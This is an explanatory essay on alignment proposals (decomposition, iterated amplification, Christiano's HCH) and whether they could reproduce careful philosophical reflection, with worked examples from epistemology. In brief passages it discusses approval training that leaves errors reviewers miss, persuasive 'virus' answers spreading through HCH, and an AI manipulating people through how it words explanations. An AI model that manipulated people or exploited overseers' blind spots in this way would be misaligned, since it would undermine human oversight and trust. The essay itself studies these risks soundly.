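# Amplification and Decomposition Applied to Philosophical Reasoning

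## How splitting a question into parts is meant to extend human judgement

Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones whose answers can be combined to answer the original. Several researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed it as a way to extend human judgement. Many workers, human or machine, each handle a small part of a problem that is too large for any of them, and a person puts the parts together. Paul Christiano developed the best-known version while at OpenAI, and Ought, a non-profit research group, tried the idea with human workers. Most of the evidence comes from tasks such as reading, programming puzzles and arithmetic. Philosophy is a harder case, and it is unclear whether combining small contributions could reproduce one person's long, careful reflection on a philosophical problem.

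### Why philosophy has no answer key

To improve a model at a task, a developer needs a training signal, which is a way of scoring the model's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score the labelling of a photograph. Neither can provide the signal for a task like designing a transit system, because one person cannot take in enough of the problem and the results arrive years later.

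Answers are harder to check in philosophy than in transit planning, because a transit system eventually runs well or badly, a comparison Joe Carlsmith makes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Forecasts are also hard to grade today, but forecasters can practise on short-range questions that are soon resolved. Philosophers, especially in ethics, never get such answers to practise on. They can see a consensus form, but that doesn't settle whether the consensus is right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions "conceptual", meaning that nobody has access to the true answer or an agreed method for finding it, but people can make progress by weighing arguments.

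*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the alternative of training a model on approval, by rewarding whatever philosophy human readers rate highly, is risky wherever human judgement has systematic flaws. Such training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. Another alternative removes the human from the process. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small language model wrote eight answers to each moral prompt, compared every pair in both orders (56 comparisons per prompt), and received its own overall preferences as the reward. The paper's subtitle describes the resulting models as "decisive but pliable".

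Cooper and colleagues offer a better starting point, the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They collected 951 critiques of philosophical and political positions, with expert ratings. One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is" by arguing that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, presumably because reporting a belief does not endorse it. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. They did not have to settle how facts relate to values before judging either critique. If people can judge pieces of philosophy without knowing the answers, a procedure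 that builds answers from such pieces can at least draw on those judgements.

### Decomposition, amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, gives a small example of decomposition. Suppose a question-answering system replies "I don't know" when asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person can instead ask it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person can then conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble, so together they have answered a question that the system could not answer alone.

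This is amplification: making a person or model more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to many copies or assistants. Ought's *Factored Cognition* scales it up in a thought experiment. Take the questions you can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once. Then give every copy 100 copies of its own. One layer of assistants adds up to about 25 hours of thought, two layers to about 2,500 hours, and three to about 250,000, which is more than a hundred working years. Nobody in the tree has thought for longer than 15 minutes. (Christiano's name for the idealised limit, a person helped by copies of themselves who have the same help, is HCH.)

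Nobody can afford trees of that size for long, and distillation is the proposed remedy. It means training one fast model to imitate the output of the slow amplified system. That model becomes the assistant in the next round, the person does better with the improved assistant, and a new model learns to imitate the result. The alternation goes by the name of iterated amplification:

A(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(n)))

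Here H is the human and A(n) is the assistant model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A(n)) is the slow team of H and copies of A(n), in which H answers questions by asking the copies subquestions. Distil is the training step, which uses the team's questions and answers as examples to produce a single fast model, A(n+1). Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the same loop in different notation, where a model M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M), a human with access to M.

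The loop can start with an untrained model. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the model at first answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. The model then learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. With the model's help, H can answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers in turn. The assistants need not be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

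The scheme uses no outside score, so the standard of a good answer lies in how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers, which usually involves, in their words, "both facts and value judgments". This makes the scheme interesting for philosophy, because a person who can tell a good way of combining considerations about fairness from a bad one doesn't need a list of correct moral views. But if H combines the considerations badly, nothing in the loop corrects the mistake.

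Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, using a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing program, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of depth, because one correct answer depends on several correct answers below it. So the loop can run and stay stable, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

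### A text that nobody reads in full

Splitting also helps when a question is about a document too long for any one worker to read. The person at the top can often divide the question without having read the document, and each division depends on less of the text than the one before.

Suppose an inquiry into a harbour accident produces a 600-page transcript, and no worker may read more than ten pages. The question is whether the harbour master changed his account of when he learned that the lock gate was faulty.

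The worker at the top reads none of the transcript herself. She sends down a pointer to it and asks for every passage in which the harbour master says when he learned of the fault. The worker at the second level cannot read 600 pages either, so he cuts the transcript into 60 stretches and sends each to a worker at the third level, who must copy out any such statement with its page number or reply "none". Fifty-seven reply "none" and three send back quotations. On page 38 the harbour master says he heard in March, on page 214 that the engineer told him at the inspection, and on page 590 that it was March. The second-level worker joins these into a list and passes it up. The top worker now needs the date of the inspection, so she sends down a second request. It goes out over the same 60 stretches, and one worker finds the date, 9 January, which is passed back up. The answer is yes, because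 the harbour master gave March twice and January once.

Nobody has read the whole transcript, and the answer is correct but may be incomplete. For example, he might mention on page 301 that he had ordered a replacement part for the gate the previous November. The worker with that page, looking only for statements about when he learned of the fault, would report finding none. Someone reading straight through would probably have noticed that the order mattered. The team can still catch it if the top worker asks for anything he did that makes sense only if he already knew, but she would have to think of that question without having seen the page that prompts it.

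### The factored cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition means solving a complex task by splitting it among workers who each have little time or context. The factored cognition hypothesis is that this works for most tasks. The hypothesis can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Splitting a question into parts can mean having workers *produce* the answer in parts, which is called factored generation. Christiano gives the hard case of a team that must write a very good textbook on general relativity, whose members each work for a single day and have never studied calculus. Perhaps no one can come to understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people who somehow still write correct sentences about it. He says that this "sounds like a hard problem", and some philosophical work resembles it.

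Splitting a question into parts can also mean that workers judge in parts an answer that someone else produced whole. This is called factored evaluation, and it seems a more modest hope for philosophy, since a philosopher could have the insight in the ordinary way and leave only the checking to others. Christiano suspects that the difference between producing answers in parts and judging them in parts is superficial, because a group that can evaluate arguments can build them much more easily. That inference seems too quick for philosophy, since proposing and testing arguments works only if good ones are proposed often enough, and good new arguments may be rare. Judging in parts also has its own difficulties. Cooper and colleagues think that an argument is easier to evaluate alongside the existing arguments and theories around it, but a worker with little context sees few of these. Combining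 the verdicts is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues point out that every piece of evidence can be sound while the overall assessment is badly wrong, if the pieces share assumptions and the person combining them treats them as independent. They doubt that existing methods of splitting up oversight have a good solution to this.

Finally, the hypothesis can be a claim about distillation, that a trained model can *imitate* the whole tree. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to drop the tree's structure, and they say it may learn to treat the problem holistically. That could be a gain if the model compresses a clumsy tree into something closer to understanding. But a model that can imitate a tree might equally well imitate a group of philosophers who had talked for a month, so successful imitation does not show that the splitting worked. Ought values factored cognition partly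 because it lets people supervise the steps of reasoning as well as the results. That supervision may be lost, because a model that has learned only from top-level questions and answers no longer lays out the steps.

### What careful reflection involves

Whether philosophical questions could be split up this way depends on how philosophers reason. The standard account is that they use reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit one another. Nelson Goodman described this method for logic in the 1950s. On his account, we accept a rule of inference because it yields inferences we accept, and we give up an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in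 moral and political philosophy.

Reflection of this kind begins with judgements that a person makes when she knows the relevant facts, is not scared or upset, and does not stand to gain from the answer. Rawls calls these "considered judgments". The phrase is awkward here because, in writing on alignment, a person's considered judgement is what she would conclude after reflecting as long and as carefully as she wished.

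She then looks for principles that account for her judgements. Suppose she would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, so she drafts the principle that one should always save the greater number. That principle also requires her to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, which horrifies her. She can drop the principle, narrow it, or decide that her reaction is mistaken. Peter Singer argues for the last of these, because he thinks our horror at the footbridge is an evolved response to killing at close quarters and has no moral weight. If he persuades her, a claim from evolutionary psychology has changed her ethics, and the change may also affect her views on war or medicine. Philosophers call this version *wide* reflective equilibrium, because it takes in rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories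 from other fields. The narrow version only makes the judgements she started with more consistent. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version.

Much of this work looks easy to delegate. Separate workers could collect cases, list rival principles, or work out what a principle implies for a case, and report their answers in a short message. The mutual adjustment is harder to delegate, because any judgement may have to give way to any other. For example, Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, requires that background theories have support from something other than the judgements that already support the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who fails this requirement. He believes that no one should be very badly off, and he defends this with two theories, that no one should be badly off except through their own choice, and that no one is responsible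 for their choices. But he believes the theory about responsibility only because he already thinks that no one should be very badly off. A worker who checks the inference will find nothing wrong with it. Only someone who knows where the premises came from can see that the reasoning is circular. Bowkis and colleagues find much the same problem in adding up evidence.

The order of reflection also matters. Rawls accepted that one person might be able to reach several equilibria, and that the course of her thinking could affect which one she reaches. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order in which cases were presented influenced even professional philosophers' judgements, and that expertise did not reduce the effect. Whoever decides which subquestions are asked first may therefore be steering the conclusion. It is also fairer to judge a decomposed procedure by whether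 a careful thinker could have reached its answer than by whether one particular careful thinker did.

There is also no ready set of instructions to give the workers. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, remark that philosophers have constantly invoked the method but almost never tried to state it formally, and then offer a formal model of their own. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) recasts it as a learning procedure for language models and links coherence to greater accuracy. In 1979, Richard Brandt pressed the worry that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be fiction. Defenders reply that the justification comes from what the person considered and revised along the way. If they are right, a tree of workers would have to do more than arrive at a coherent set of beliefs. One worker, or some arrangement of them, would have to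 notice that a judgement about a case conflicts with a principle, decide which to revise, and then adjust everything that depends on it. It is an open question which of these steps are still possible when each worker sees only a small piece of the problem for a few minutes.

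## Christiano's HCH: a person who can consult copies of themselves

Reflective equilibrium is a standard for one person's thinking, but to judge a team of short-lived workers, one also needs to know what answer the team would reach if everything went well. Paul Christiano proposed a definition of that answer in *Humans Consulting HCH* in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. It answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he were asked that question and had the same machine to help him. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and Christiano credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, with the idea of an acronym that contains itself.

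Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post, he called it "a pretty problematic model" with few rivals.

### A few days of thought and an oracle

HCH grew out of an earlier definition of considered judgement, which Christiano gave in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. His considered judgement about a question is whatever he would conclude after spending a few days trying to answer it. During that time he may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. He may also ask an oracle any other question, and it immediately replies with his considered judgement about that question, which is what he would conclude after a few days on it with the same oracle.

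This looks circular, because the definition contains the term it defines. Christiano makes it precise as follows. Let J be any rule that assigns answers to questions, and let R(J) be the answers he would give if he took a few days over each question with J as his oracle. Then J reflects his considered judgement if

J = R(J)

In other words, he could consult J about anything and would still give J's answers. Mathematicians call such a J a fixed point. Christiano calls it a reflective equilibrium, meaning only that further thought would change nothing. In such an equilibrium, principles and judgements about cases fit together only if the person doing the thinking makes them fit.

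By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one such J always exists, as long as J may answer at random. Randomness is needed for questions like "Will your answer to this question be no?" The person asks J the same question and has to give the opposite of its reply, so no definite reply from J can match the person's answer. But a J that says yes half the time and no half the time is a fixed point, because reversing its replies leaves the odds unchanged.

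A fixed point can exist without being useful, so Christiano also gives reasons to expect good ones. Suppose he wants to know whether White can win from some position in chess. For each of White's moves, he asks the oracle whether White still wins once it is Black's turn. If any reply is yes, White wins. A copy who receives a position that is already checkmate reports the result. Each answer is right if the answers it relies on are right, so his considered judgement about chess could be perfect even if he plays badly. He admits that most questions do not break up so neatly. Philosophy has no equivalent of checkmate, so a philosopher who splits a question about fairness may only arrive at smaller questions about fairness.

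Christiano also objects to his own definition. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be about as bad as her first reaction, because she would not know what to ask the oracle, and perhaps adults are in the same position and cannot tell. He thinks there is a good chance they are not, since an adult knows to ask how to approach a question and can take in the reply within a few days. On this view, more consultation keeps helping anyone above some threshold of competence. Chess provides some support, since an adult with the oracle would probably play perfectly while the child would still play terribly. It is weaker evidence about philosophy, where nobody has a set of known correct answers to compare with.

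### How the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway, a commenter on the HCH post, asked how the process ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, and nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that some strategies fail in this way but others work. Hugh can answer the questions he is able to and split only those that are too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might think he could prove it with lemmas A, B and C, and send each to a copy. The copy with A might want three smaller lemmas, and the copy with the first of those might see a proof straight away. The copies then pass their answers back up. Hugh can note on each question how many splits lie above it, so that a copy who sees a high number knows to stop, and a copy who gets stuck can report that. The process is wasteful, since copies in different branches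 may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

Kennaway then suggested a stricter rule, under which Hugh asks only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-founded ordering, meaning one that cannot go down forever. Every chain of questions then ends with a copy who answers unaided. That copy's answer depends only on what Hugh is like, and each answer above it depends only on Hugh and the answers below, so there is exactly one HCH for a given Hugh. But Kennaway doubted that this gains much, writing that it yields only "the same answer that unaided Hugh would have got, but faster".

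That would be a large gain for philosophy, because Hugh might need thousands of years on his own. A patient Hugh with enough paper could work through the whole tree himself, one question at a time, so a well-founded HCH cannot do anything he couldn't. It is uncertain whether HCH does as well as a Hugh who remembers everything he has thought.

### When several answers fit the definition

A well-founded order suits proofs better than it suits ethics. In reflective equilibrium, principles and judgements about cases support each other. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. He asks a copy whether one should always save the greater number. That copy tests the principle by asking another copy whether the push is wrong, which is Hugh's original question. Both "the push is wrong, and the principle fails" and "the push is right, and the principle holds"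 are stable pairs of answers.

The commenter cousin_it raised the general problem with Christiano, who agreed that unless the queries are well-founded, specifying the human does not determine what HCH is, because a class of solutions satisfies the definition. One of cousin_it's examples was an HCH that is irrationally convinced that God exists but holds that nobody can communicate the proof. Christiano thought that if one of the solutions is bad, people would have to rule it out themselves and should not count on a method to find the right one by itself.

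Another example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano had described this in the earlier Arbital post as a virus, V. If the oracle answers every question with V, and reading V makes him reply with V, then J = R(J) holds. He thought this extreme case unlikely, since he can answer some questions without consulting anything, and such a text may not exist. Milder versions worried him more. Suppose that, after looking for the best moral theory, he asks the oracle "What is the best moral theory?" and adopts its reply if he prefers it to his own. This search is efficient, because a good theory that turns up even occasionally will spread through the system and stay there. But a theory that is merely very persuasive will spread the same way.

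Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to check everything. Before reading an answer, Hugh can ask whether reading it would lead him into a mistake. He can also repeat a comparison in different ways and see whether the results agree. Christiano compares this to running a computer that makes errors, which works only if the correcting step removes more errors than it adds. In philosophy, a bad argument that appeals to Hugh will probably also appeal to the copy of Hugh who checks it.

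Christiano would otherwise fall back on well-founded queries. The circular footbridge questions can be made well-founded by including the history of the discussion in each one, as in "Given that we judged the push wrong in round one and weakened the principle in round two, what should we think in round three?" The process then ends at whatever round the copies choose and gives a single answer, but that answer may depend on which question came first, as it did for the professional philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied. Persuasive errors can also spread through a well-founded tree, because a copy far down may return a gripping but mistaken argument that each copy passes to the one above.

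### Strong HCH: follow-up messages and pointers

In plain HCH, also known as weak HCH, a copy receives one question, returns one answer and disappears. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes strong HCH, in which the copies can also communicate directly and share an external memory. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes two devices that serve a similar purpose.

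A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of data. Hugh cannot read a list of a million items, but he can receive a pointer to it, open the part he needs, and pass the pointer on without looking at the rest. Hugh can also send follow-up messages. When he writes to a copy, he gets back a reply and a pointer to the copy in its new state. He can then write to that copy again, return to the copy as it was before the last message and ask something different, or give the pointer to someone else who wants to question the copy.

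This could matter a good deal in philosophy. Suppose Hugh asks whether equality is valuable in itself and the reply is "yes, but less than I expected". In plain HCH he can only send that remark to a fresh copy, who has to guess the reason for it, whereas in strong HCH he can ask the copy who wrote it what surprised him. Real workers cannot go back to an earlier state of mind, so Ought suggests that different people could answer successive messages by reading the same written record. They would not know what the original worker had in mind but did not write down.

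Neither device increases what a worker can take in during a day. Zhu considers how the HCH of someone who knows no calculus could work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this would be hard for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where the knowledge would be stored in the shared memory and the humans would work on it like ants in a colony. He says he is somewhat confused about the details.

### Could HCH stand in for long reflection?

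Zhu presents HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would think about a topic after thinking about it for arbitrarily long. The simplest way to do this is a relay, which Ought calls iteration. Hugh thinks for a day, writes notes, and hands them to a fresh copy, who thinks for another day. A thousand copies in a row are like one man who thinks for a thousand days but wakes each morning with no memory except his notebook. HCH can do that and can also split the work among branches. The argument that it could reproduce long reflection needs four premises:

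1. The question factors. Some set of smaller questions exists whose answers would settle it, and the same holds for each of those until the questions are small enough for one worker.
2. A short-lived worker can find a good split, without already having the understanding that the split is meant to produce.
3. The answers fit into messages. A worker can write down whatever matters in what they learned, and a reader can absorb it in the time available.
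4. The workers stay prudent. They answer honestly, and they neither fall for bad arguments nor pass them on.

If all four hold at every level, HCH should reach an answer at least as good as the one the person would reach alone, given enough time. In support of factoring, Zhu claims that all difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones. For example, work on a hard mathematical problem divides into thinking of approaches and trying each one. Thinking of approaches divides further into noticing features of the problem and asking whether one has solved anything similar. But such a chain is much easier to trace once someone has had the insight. A worker has to choose the next link beforehand, so the claim gives less support to the premise about finding splits.

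Prudence is also harder than it sounds. Zhu grants that a person who approves each step in a series might still end up at almost any conclusion, even if nobody is trying to manipulate them. He thinks this problem is potentially severe but not fatal, partly because he expects more rational people to be harder to lead astray.

The argument is most plausible in a case like choosing a home. Suppose someone would consider 300 cities, each with 30 neighbourhoods, and cares about 30 features such as safety, price and how easy it is to walk to the shops. With unlimited time, she would visit all 9,000 neighbourhoods. With enough copies of herself, she can send one to check each feature of each neighbourhood, which makes 270,000 short errands. For each neighbourhood, another copy combines the 30 reports into an overall judgement. Copies then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs, keeping the better of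 each pair, until one is left after 14 rounds. The question divides into parts in an obvious way, most of the reports are short, and nobody has much reason to mislead anyone.

The weak point is the list of features. Someone who spent years visiting neighbourhoods would change her mind about what she wanted. Around the fortieth visit she might realise that she keeps liking places where people sit outside in the evening, which was not on her list. She would then see later visits differently and perhaps reconsider the earlier ones. A copy told to report on safety will report only on safety. The person at the top can partly fix this by asking the copies what struck them that was not on the list, and sending out a second round of errands. But she doesn't have time to read a reply from each of 270,000 copies, so other copies will have to decide which replies are worth passing on.

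Philosophical reflection is more like the later visits than the postcards. A philosopher could have copies check 300 moral theories against 30 test cases each, and the results might be useful. But the philosopher may change their mind about which judgements on the cases to trust as they examine each theory.

A sceptic can go further and question whether HCH would resemble one person thinking for a long time, since it is more like an infinite bureaucracy in which people with short appointments give tasks to others like them. Defenders can reply that the resemblance need not be exact. For many purposes, a large team of non-experts only has to do as well as one expert, and the comparison to a person thinking for ages is only meant to make that seem possible. They can add that HCH at least has a definition, while nobody knows exactly what it would mean for a person to think for 10,000 years.

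That reply works for building a rocket, because a rocket can fly whether or not the team's reasoning resembled anyone's. It works less well for philosophy, where there may be no independent way to tell whether an answer is right. In that case, Hugh's main reason to accept the answer is that he would have reached it himself on reflection, and anyone who gives up the resemblance to Hugh's own reasoning has to find another reason.

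### A billion days of work, or ten days of thought

In the same comment thread, cousin_it asked what HCH could do if limited to ten levels, ten queries per person, and one day for each person to think. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from "no calculus to general relativity", at least if the workers could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

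With one person on the top level, ten on the next and a hundred below them, the tree contains

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 person-days

or about 3 million years of work. Einstein took about ten years to get from special relativity to the general theory, so the tree is not short of time in total. But exactly a billion of those days, nine-tenths of the whole, belong to people on the bottom level, who have nobody to consult. They start the day without calculus, and cousin_it pointed out that a day is not enough to become fluent in it. When cousin_it asked what a typical day would look like at each level, Christiano did not reply in the thread.

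Much depends on whether a query may wait for the answer to the previous one. Suppose that everyone has to send all ten queries at once. The whole tree then finishes in about ten days, because the longest path through it passes through ten people. Three million years of work goes in, but no idea in the tree has more than ten days of consecutive thought behind it. Now suppose instead that each query waits for the last answer. A tree with n levels takes

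T(n) = 1 + 10 × T(n−1) days, with T(1) = 1

and for ten levels that comes to 1,111,111,111 days. The number of people and the amount of work are the same, but nothing happens in parallel any more, so each day's thought can build on all the days before it. The person at the top can ask for a first lesson in calculus, include the result in a request for a second lesson, and continue from there. In effect, the tree can run the relay with the notebook for 3 million years.

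The first arrangement suits choosing a home, where the tasks hardly depend on each other. Reflective equilibrium needs the second, because a philosopher has to know whether they have given up one principle before deciding what to ask about the next.

HCH's definition lets a person wait for the answer to each query, since the machine replies instantly. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, described this as freezing time for each person while the copies below work out an answer. Real workers can't be frozen, so Ought considers stopping the worker's clock during the wait, but the worker can then keep thinking, which largely defeats the time limit. One could also require the worker to write a simple rule in advance for combining the answers, but then the worker couldn't change their mind after reading them. Ought prefers to have a new person take over after every answer, working from notes. Queries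 can still be asked in sequence this way, but each new person lacks the previous worker's memory.

One of Zhu's arguments also relies on sheer volume of thought. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes the same progress take 100 times as long. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion. Cousin_it's tree would need only three more levels to supply that much work. But the ratios are guesses, and Zhu's mathematician can spend a century getting used to an idea, which nobody in the tree can do.

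### From a definition to something people could build

So far HCH has served as a definition of what a person would conclude on reflection. People can test such a definition only against their intuitions about reflection, for example, that a considered view should take in many perspectives and change only when something new comes up. HCH can fail this test. If Hugh is very public-spirited and receives a trivial question, he might use his reply to pass on something more important, such as a cure for a disease, instead of giving his considered judgement on the question.

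Researchers also treat HCH as a scheme for aligning AI, and judge it by whether they can build a useful and safe approximation. Christiano defines versions that do not require infinitely many people. If P is an algorithm that predicts human answers, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, and Christiano suspects it would be less capable. He also sees a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded human will refuse more help.

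His earlier Arbital post shows how such a system could go wrong in training. He would answer 1% of the questions himself with the predictor's help, train it on his answers, and let it guess the other 99%. If the training questions are random strings of text, nearly all of them will be meaningless. The predictor could then be right 99.999% of the time and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. So he has the predictor generate its own training questions by guessing which ones are likely to come up. That helps with common questions, but the predictor would still get little training on a rare philosophical question, which may come up once and matter a great deal.

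When HCH is treated as a scheme, it no longer has to resemble a particular person. Zhu tells readers to picture AI assistants in the boxes instead of humans, and to expect only that the result will reason in ways they approve of, not that it will think as they do or reach their conclusions. He also says that Christiano's agenda aims to give people the kind of help they might get from 1,000 competent colleagues over ten years, rather than to build assistants that can make centuries' worth of philosophical progress. He thinks a team like that could make substantial progress on how philosophy works.

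Computer scientists can leave out the human and ask what a tree of simple devices could compute. Ought notes that with recursion and pointers it could carry out any computation, since each worker only has to perform one step of a program. This is true but has little bearing on considered judgement, because workers who move symbols according to rules they do not understand contribute no judgement of their own. Any wisdom in the result comes from the program, which somebody would have to write.

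### Black boxes, white boxes and human-like philosophy

In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), the computer engineer Wei Dai had already described three ways to build an AI that would face unsolved philosophical problems. Its builders could solve the problems first and code in the solutions, but they would have to anticipate every problem the AI will ever meet. They could have the AI use the minds of human philosophers as a "black box", without themselves understanding how philosophy is done. Or they could understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm, which Dai called a "white box".

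Dai classified an early proposal of Christiano's as a black-box approach and gave two reasons to worry about it. First, it is hard to test something one does not understand. Second, the AI seemed to need superhuman power before it could solve any philosophical problems, so nobody could safely test it beforehand, and it might do harm in the meantime. He thought the white-box approach might be the most promising, mainly because so few people had tried it that nobody knew how hard it was, but he was not optimistic about it.

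HCH came three years later and combines the black-box and white-box approaches. Hugh's mind is a black box, because he does the philosophical thinking and nobody needs to know how, but anyone can write down the procedure around him. How much each contributes depends on how long Hugh has. The splitting hardly matters if every copy has a lifetime, but if every copy has one minute, somebody has to work out how to do philosophy in one-minute steps, which would bring them close to a white-box method. Building up from small trees, as iterated amplification does, also eases Dai's worry about testing, since people can try a small tree before building a powerful one. They would still need a way to tell whether its philosophy was any good.

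Joe Carlsmith has a similar target in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. By "human-like" he means the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He cares about it because philosophers extend concepts to unfamiliar cases, and AI systems will have to do that constantly. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to, say, medical experiments on pigs, and that we may still want AI systems to do it our way. If so, there is no neutral answer to whose philosophy they should do. HCH fits this view well, since it is always the HCH of a particular person.

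Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of human-like philosophy more or less by default, and thinks the main challenge is to make it disposed to do only that kind. In Christiano's HCH, the copies of Hugh are already disposed to do philosophy as Hugh does, and the doubt is whether a crowd of them with a day each is capable of it. Carlsmith also does not think anyone needs to know yet what procedure would settle the great philosophical questions, only how to take the next few steps well. On his view, alignment could succeed even if HCH is a poor definition of enlightened judgement.

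He makes an exception for some concepts that AI systems may have to get right early, and his main example is manipulation. An AI might know that a person's answer to a question will depend on how the AI explains it. The AI then cannot find out what counts as manipulation just by asking. The same problem can arise inside HCH even when every copy is honest. Whoever words a subquestion may unintentionally determine the answer, and in plain HCH the copy who receives it sees only the wording.

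## Two philosophical questions taken apart: knowledge and population ethics

HCH can stand in for long reflection only if philosophical questions split into smaller ones and a worker with little time can find the split. Both conditions are easier to judge with real examples, so this section breaks down the questions of whether knowledge is justified true belief and whether an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people. The two trees of subquestions are original illustrations that draw on the published philosophy. Nobody has run them with real workers, and they benefit from hindsight, since it is easy to include a subquestion when one already knows where it leads.

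### Is knowledge justified true belief?

The proposed definition has three conditions. Someone knows a claim if and only if

1. the claim is true,
2. they believe it, and
3. their belief is justified.

The truth condition excludes false beliefs, so nobody can know that 84 is a prime number. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses, such as when a man feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails and it does. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Edmund Gettier attributed close variants of the definition to Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, who had published them a few years earlier.

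A worker at the top could split the question like this:

- Is knowledge justified true belief?
  - Can anyone know something false?
  - Can anyone know something without believing it?
  - Can anyone know something without being justified in believing it?
  - Can anyone have a justified true belief and still not know?
    - Look for a case that involves eyesight.
    - Look for a case that involves testimony.
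    - Look for a case that involves inference.
    - For each case found, is the belief true, is it justified, and does the person know?

The questions about falsehood, belief and justification come straight from the wording of the definition. Philosophers disagree somewhat about the answers. Colin Radford, for instance, described a quiz contestant who correctly says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 but thinks he is guessing, and held that the man knows the date without believing it. Still, a top worker who asked only these three questions would probably report that the definition holds up, because they test whether each condition is necessary but not whether the three together are sufficient.

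Gettier asked whether justified true belief is enough for knowledge. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket, and he has never counted them.

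Once somebody asks for a case like this, the search suits a large team. A thousand workers can each try a different setting without talking to one another, and one good counterexample is enough even if nearly all of them find nothing. Checking the result takes minutes, because the checker needs only the story and the definition. The verdict that Smith is justified relies on two assumptions that Gettier states: a person can be justified in believing something false, and a person who deduces a claim from a justified belief is justified in believing that claim too. A checker who doubts either assumption can send it down the tree as a separate question.

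Asking for a counterexample seems to have been harder than finding one. Suitable cases already existed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) recounts. In about 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot and finds real water there under a rock. Before Ayer and Chisholm published their definitions, Bertrand Russell had described a man who reads the right time from a stopped clock. The familiar story still exaggerates the delay. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers never widely accepted the definition, which was spelled out mostly by its critics, so the history doesn't show that generations of philosophers looked for a counterexample and failed. But Ayer and Chisholm had as much time as they wanted to work on their definitions, and a story about coins refutes both of the ones they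 published.

Hugh could also instruct every copy in the tree to look for cases that meet a proposed definition but aren't instances of the concept, as philosophers now routinely do. Instructions like this can cover the questions philosophers already know to ask.

### The search for a fourth condition

After 1963 many epistemologists tried to repair the definition of knowledge by adding a condition. This work divides well into a tree of subtasks because each round has the same form: one worker proposes a condition, many look for counterexamples, and a few check the results.

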